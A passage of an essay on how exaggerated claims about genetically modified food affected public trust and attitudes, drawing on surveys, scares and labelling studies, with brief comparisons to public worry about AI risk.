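If governments slowed AI development and no catastrophe followed, it would be harder than it was after Y2K to tell whether the precautions had worked or the danger had been exaggerated. Extinction would affect every country, so none could serve as a comparison the way Italy did for Y2K. For lesser harms, such as accidents with AI agents, researchers could still compare places with strict and loose rules.

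## Genetically modified food: large claims on both sides

Most people stopped worrying about Y2K after its deadline passed, but the argument about genetically modified (GM) food has no deadline and has lasted more than thirty years. Scientists alter the DNA of GM crops directly, often by adding a gene from another species, so that the plants can, for example, survive weedkiller or poison the insects that eat them. Farmers began to grow GM crops on a large scale in 1996. By 2018 the crops covered 191.7 million hectares in 26 countries, according to *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* (Ichim, 2020). About 121,000 of those hectares were in the European Union, all in Spain and Portugal.

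### Monsters and miracles

Paul Lewis, an English professor in Boston, coined the word "Frankenfood" in a letter to the New York Times in June 1992. He suggested that if companies wanted to sell such food, it was time to "gather the villagers, light some torches and head to the castle". In February 1999 the Daily Mirror, a British tabloid, drew the prime minister, Tony Blair, as Frankenstein's monster because he had said he ate GM food and thought it safe. The word contains no number, but it suggests a danger that its makers cannot control, and lack of control is much of what makes people dread a hazard.

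The industry's claims were just as large. Monsanto, the American company that dominated the market for GM seed, told Europeans in a 1998 advertising campaign that food biotechnology would feed starving future generations and worrying about them would not. Britain's advertising regulator later upheld several complaints about the campaign. In July 2000 Time magazine put Golden Rice, which scientists had modified to supply vitamin A, on its cover with the claim that it "could save a million kids a year". No country let farmers grow it commercially until the Philippines did in 2021, and a Philippine court revoked the permit in 2024. Supporters blame campaigners and regulators for the delay, so the rice's slow progress doesn't show that the estimate was exaggerated.

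The evidence supports neither the monsters nor the end of hunger. In 2014 Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined the results of 147 studies and found that GM crops had raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37% on average, with larger gains in developing countries. A review by the American National Academies in 2016 found no persuasive evidence that GM crops had harmed health or the environment, as quoted in Pacific Standard's *Do Scientists Understand Genetically Modified Foods?*

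### Three scares

In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said on British television that GM potatoes had stunted rats' growth and weakened their immune systems. The potatoes were experimental and not on sale, and he had not yet published the study. The institute suspended him within days. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed the work in 1999 and judged it badly flawed, but The Lancet published part of it that autumn. Supporters of GM food thought he had announced his result too early, while opponents thought the authorities had silenced him.

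StarLink was a variety of maize that American regulators had approved only for animal feed, because they could not rule out that one of its proteins caused allergies. In September 2000 campaigners announced that they had found it in taco shells, and companies recalled hundreds of products. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention examined 28 people who seemed to have had allergic reactions and found no sign that the protein was responsible. But the campaigners were right that companies and regulators had failed to keep the maize out of human food.

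In September 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini published a two-year study of rats that ate GM maize, a weedkiller or both. The paper included photographs of rats with enormous tumours. A French news magazine announced on its cover that GM organisms were poisons. Séralini had used groups of only ten rats, from a strain that often develops tumours in old age. The journal retracted the paper in November 2013 because the results were inconclusive, although its editor found no evidence of fraud. Another journal republished it in 2014.

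Alarming claims also affected government decisions. In 2002 Zambia refused GM maize as food aid while more than two million of its people faced hunger, and its president called the maize poison.

British ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, but in March 1996, shortly before GM food arrived in Europe, they announced that cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease", had probably infected people with a fatal brain disease. Europeans therefore had good reason to doubt the next official assurance.

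### Attitudes over three decades

The European Commission's opinion surveys, called Eurobarometer, have covered GM food since the 1990s. Ichim collected the results up to 2019, and Eurobarometer's *Food safety in the EU* (2025) has the latest. These are percentages:

| Year | Support developing GM food | Worried about GM ingredients | Name GM ingredients among their main food concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
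| 1996 | 50 | – | – |
| 1999 | 39 | – | – |
| 2002 | 42 | – | – |
| 2005 | 32 | 63 | – |
| 2010 | 26 | 66 | – |
| 2019 | – | – | 27 |
| 2025 | – | – | 25 |

The European Union grew from 15 countries to 27 between the first and last support figures, so new members may explain some of the fall. But support also fell in many individual countries, according to Nanowerk's *Europeans and biotechnologies in 2010* (2010). Britain was an exception, even though the Pusztai affair and the "Frankenfood" headlines happened there. The most dramatic claims evidently did not produce the largest lasting loss of support.

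Ichim treats the figures for 2010 and 2019 as one series and concludes that Europeans have become much more accepting. Most of the drop from 66% to 27% probably comes from a change in the question. In 2010 interviewers asked how worried people were about each risk in turn, which measures concern. In 2019 they asked people to choose their main concerns from a list of topics they had heard of, which is closer to measuring priority. The figure for pesticide residues also fell, from 72% to 39%, and GM ingredients only slipped from sixth place among 17 risks to eighth among 15.

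By 2025 GM ingredients had fallen to ninth of 15 topics. Only the 59% of people who had heard of them could choose them, and 25% of all respondents did, or roughly 42% of those who could. Many Europeans still dislike GM food, but when interviewers asked people to name their food worries in their own words, 6% mentioned GM organisms or biotechnology and 28% mentioned chemical contaminants.

The American figures show concern rising long after the scares. Pew Research Center reported in 2015 that 88% of the members of a large American scientific association, but only 37% of the public, thought GM food generally safe to eat. This 51-point gap was the largest of the 13 between scientists and the public in the report. Two-thirds of the public thought scientists did not clearly understand the health effects. In Italy the gap was 27 points, with 81% of agricultural scientists and 54% of the public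 calling GM food safe, according to *Processes for regulating genetically modified and gene edited plants*.

The share of Americans who told Pew that GM food was worse for health than other food rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018, and was 51% in October 2019 according to Funk's *About half of U.S. adults are wary of health effects* (2020). The increase came after the National Academies had found no persuasive evidence of harm. Pew Research Center's *Publics express a mix of views on AI, childhood vaccines, food* (2020) found that a median of roughly half of people across the places surveyed thought GM food was unsafe.

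Most Americans believed the industry's promise. Funk found that 74% thought GM food was at least fairly likely to increase the world's food supply, as did 64% of those who thought it was worse for health. People could accept a large promise and still fear the product, perhaps because bigger harvests usually benefit someone else.

### Does distrust cause opposition?

According to a common theory, exaggeration does harm by reducing trust. When people catch a company or an official overstating something, they trust that source less and then doubt its assurances about safety. This theory is right only if trust shapes attitudes toward the technology. If attitudes shape trust instead, people distrust Monsanto because they dislike GM food, and catching the company in an exaggeration mainly confirms what they already felt.

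Many studies have found that people who trust institutions accept GM food more readily. The review *Building public trust and acceptance towards spray-on RNAi biopesticides* cites a survey of 342 Americans in which those who trusted the government were more likely to accept GM food. *The Effects of Epistemic Trust and Social Trust on Public Acceptance* describes Michael Siegrist's influential model, which explains acceptance by trust, perceived risks and perceived benefits. But trust and acceptance would be correlated whether trust led to acceptance or acceptance led to trust.

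*Trust in Risk Regulation* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2005) used three sets of survey data on British views of GM food to compare two accounts of how trust relates to acceptance. In the causal chain account, trust affects how risky and beneficial people think GM food is, and those judgements determine whether they find it acceptable. In the associationist account, people's answers about risk, benefit and trust all reflect a general feeling about GM food.

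The two accounts predict different patterns of correlation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trust in regulators has a correlation of 0.6 with acceptance of GM food, that perceived risk has one of −0.7 with acceptance, and that trust has one of −0.42 with perceived risk. Statisticians can calculate how strongly two of these would be related among people who give the same answer on the third. Among people who accept GM food equally, the link between trust and perceived risk would be:

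(−0.42 − 0.6 × −0.7) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.7²)) = 0

Among people who think it equally risky, the link between trust and acceptance would be:

(0.6 − (−0.42 × −0.7)) / √((1 − 0.42²)(1 − 0.7²)) ≈ 0.47

If trust affected acceptance only by changing perceived risk, the second figure should be close to zero. The associationist view predicts the first figure to be close to zero, as it is in this example.

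Poortinga and Pidgeon's data supported the associationist view, in which trust reflects how acceptable people find GM food rather than causing it. A general good or bad feeling accounted for much of the relationship between the answers. However, surveys taken at one time can't fully settle which causes which. The invented figures would look the same if trust shaped acceptance and acceptance then shaped perceived risk.

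A 2003 experiment by Lynn Frewer, Joachim Scholderer and Lone Bredahl provides better evidence about whether trust shapes attitudes or the reverse. They measured the attitudes to GM food of 1,405 people in Denmark, Germany, Italy and Britain, then gave them information about GM beer or yoghurt, attributed to an industry association, a consumer organisation or the government. Neither the information nor its stated source changed attitudes much. People's earlier attitudes to GM food predicted how much they trusted the source.

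If this is typical, exaggeration does less damage by reducing trust than the common theory implies, at least among people who have already made up their minds. Supporters of GM food could see the Séralini retraction as discrediting him, while opponents took it as proof of pressure from industry. Poortinga and Pidgeon's earlier survey showed that people without firm views are more easily swayed by bad news. Trust may also matter more when people lack personal knowledge of a hazard. The review of trust studies describes a survey of 91 people who relied on trust mainly in that situation.

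Trust and support also moved in opposite directions over time. Nanowerk reports that trust in the biotechnology industry rose by 62% between 1999 and 2010, on an index that compares trust with distrust. Support for GM food fell from 39% to 26% in the same years. *The 2010 Eurobarometer on the life sciences* reports a decline in criticism of technology based on distrust of government and industry. The main remaining objections to GM food were safety concerns, a lack of benefits and a sense that it is unnatural.

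### Confident opponents

Scientists have often hoped that better information would reduce opposition. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (2019), Philip Fernbach and colleagues tested one reason it might not. They asked 501 Americans how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they understood it, both on seven-point scales. Participants then took a true-or-false quiz of 15 questions on general science and genetics, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms.

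Stronger opponents knew less and thought they knew more. Each additional point of opposition went with a quiz score 1.35 points lower, on a scale from −45 to 45, and a self-rating about 0.26 points higher. The most extreme opponents therefore scored about 8 points lower than the mildest and rated their own understanding about 1.6 points higher. The quiz gap is only 9% of the possible range, so the average extreme opponent was only somewhat less informed. The pattern was similar in samples from France and Germany, although the link with lower knowledge was not statistically significant there. It also appeared with gene therapy but not with climate change, on which people tend to follow their political side.

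Writing for the campaign group GMWatch, Robinson (2019) objects in *Are GM food opponents stupid?* that the study labels opponents ignorant extremists. A science quiz can't show whether someone is wrong about corporate power or farming. But in a follow-up study, 73% of participants gave food safety or health as their main objection, and genetics is at least relevant to those concerns. If the most worried people also feel the best informed, correcting an exaggerated claim will have the least effect on the people who believe it most.

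### What a plain label did

Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on GM food, and it took effect on 1 July 2016. Many scientists had expected labels to work as warnings. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, compared 2,755 survey responses from Vermont with 5,116 from the rest of the country. Vermonters rated their opposition to GM food from 1 to 5, and other Americans rated their concern about it as a health hazard. The average answers were:

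| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| *Labels appear, July 2016* | | |
| November 2016 | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 |

Because the questions differed, Kolodinsky and Lusk compared changes rather than levels. Average opposition fell by 0.24 points in Vermont after the labels appeared, while concern elsewhere rose by 0.04, so Vermont's relative fall was 0.28. Their headline result, a 19% reduction in opposition, comes from a model that also allows each place its own trend over time:

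0.594 / 3.077 ≈ 19%

Dividing the simple averages in the same way gives about 8%. The larger figure depends on the assumption that opposition in Vermont, which had been rising before the law, would have kept rising without it. By March 2017 opposition was back to its level of three years earlier. The data are therefore good evidence that labels did not frighten people, but weaker evidence that labels reassured them.

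Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels may give shoppers a sense of control. Lusk also thought people were reassured when they saw the words on brands they already trusted, according to a Purdue University article by Wallheimer. The labels carried no claim about the size of a danger or a benefit, unlike nearly everything else people had heard about GM food.

### Why the concern lasted

The worst predictions about GM food, like those about Y2K, did not come true, but concern about GM food persisted. One reason is probably that the claims, like most warnings about AI, didn't say when the harm would happen. A warning that a food will eventually cause cancer is consistent with any number of healthy years. This can't be the whole explanation, because it accounts for why concern persisted but not why it rose in the United States between 2016 and 2018.

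People could also eat GM food safely for years without noticing. By 2016, Americans had eaten GM ingredients for about twenty years. Yet Pew Research Center found that only 23% of those who had heard or read a lot about GM food thought that most of their own food contained such ingredients. People can't be reassured by their continued good health if they don't know they have been eating GM food. By contrast, people usually know when they are using a chatbot. But a helpful chatbot in 2026 is weak evidence that a future system that can improve itself will be safe, so familiarity should ease fears about everyday tools more than fears of extinction.

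Low perceived benefit may have mattered more. The first GM crops helped farmers control weeds and insects but offered shoppers little noticeable benefit. Gaskell's *Agricultural Biotech And Public Attitudes In The EU* describes usefulness as a precondition for support. A cheaper, clearly labelled GM tomato purée sold well in British supermarkets from 1996 until the scares of the late 1990s. In 2010, Europeans opposed GM food by three to one, but 64% approved of gene therapy.

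Daily users of AI in the Rutgers survey were about as worried as everyone else, which suggests that visible benefits have not been enough to calm people so far. People who approve of one use of a technology don't necessarily approve of the rest, as the European results on medicine and food show. Johnson, in *US consumers show cautious optimism for AI in agriculture*, reports the same kind of variation in American views of AI in food production. Benefits probably explain people's continued use of AI better than their fears about it.

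Distrust of companies is the weakest of the usual explanations for opposition to GM food, because European support fell while trust in the industry recovered. It deserves more weight for AI. Monsanto told the public that its products were safe, and most scientists agreed, but some leaders of AI companies call their own products dangerous, so distrust of them can reflect more than dislike of the technology.
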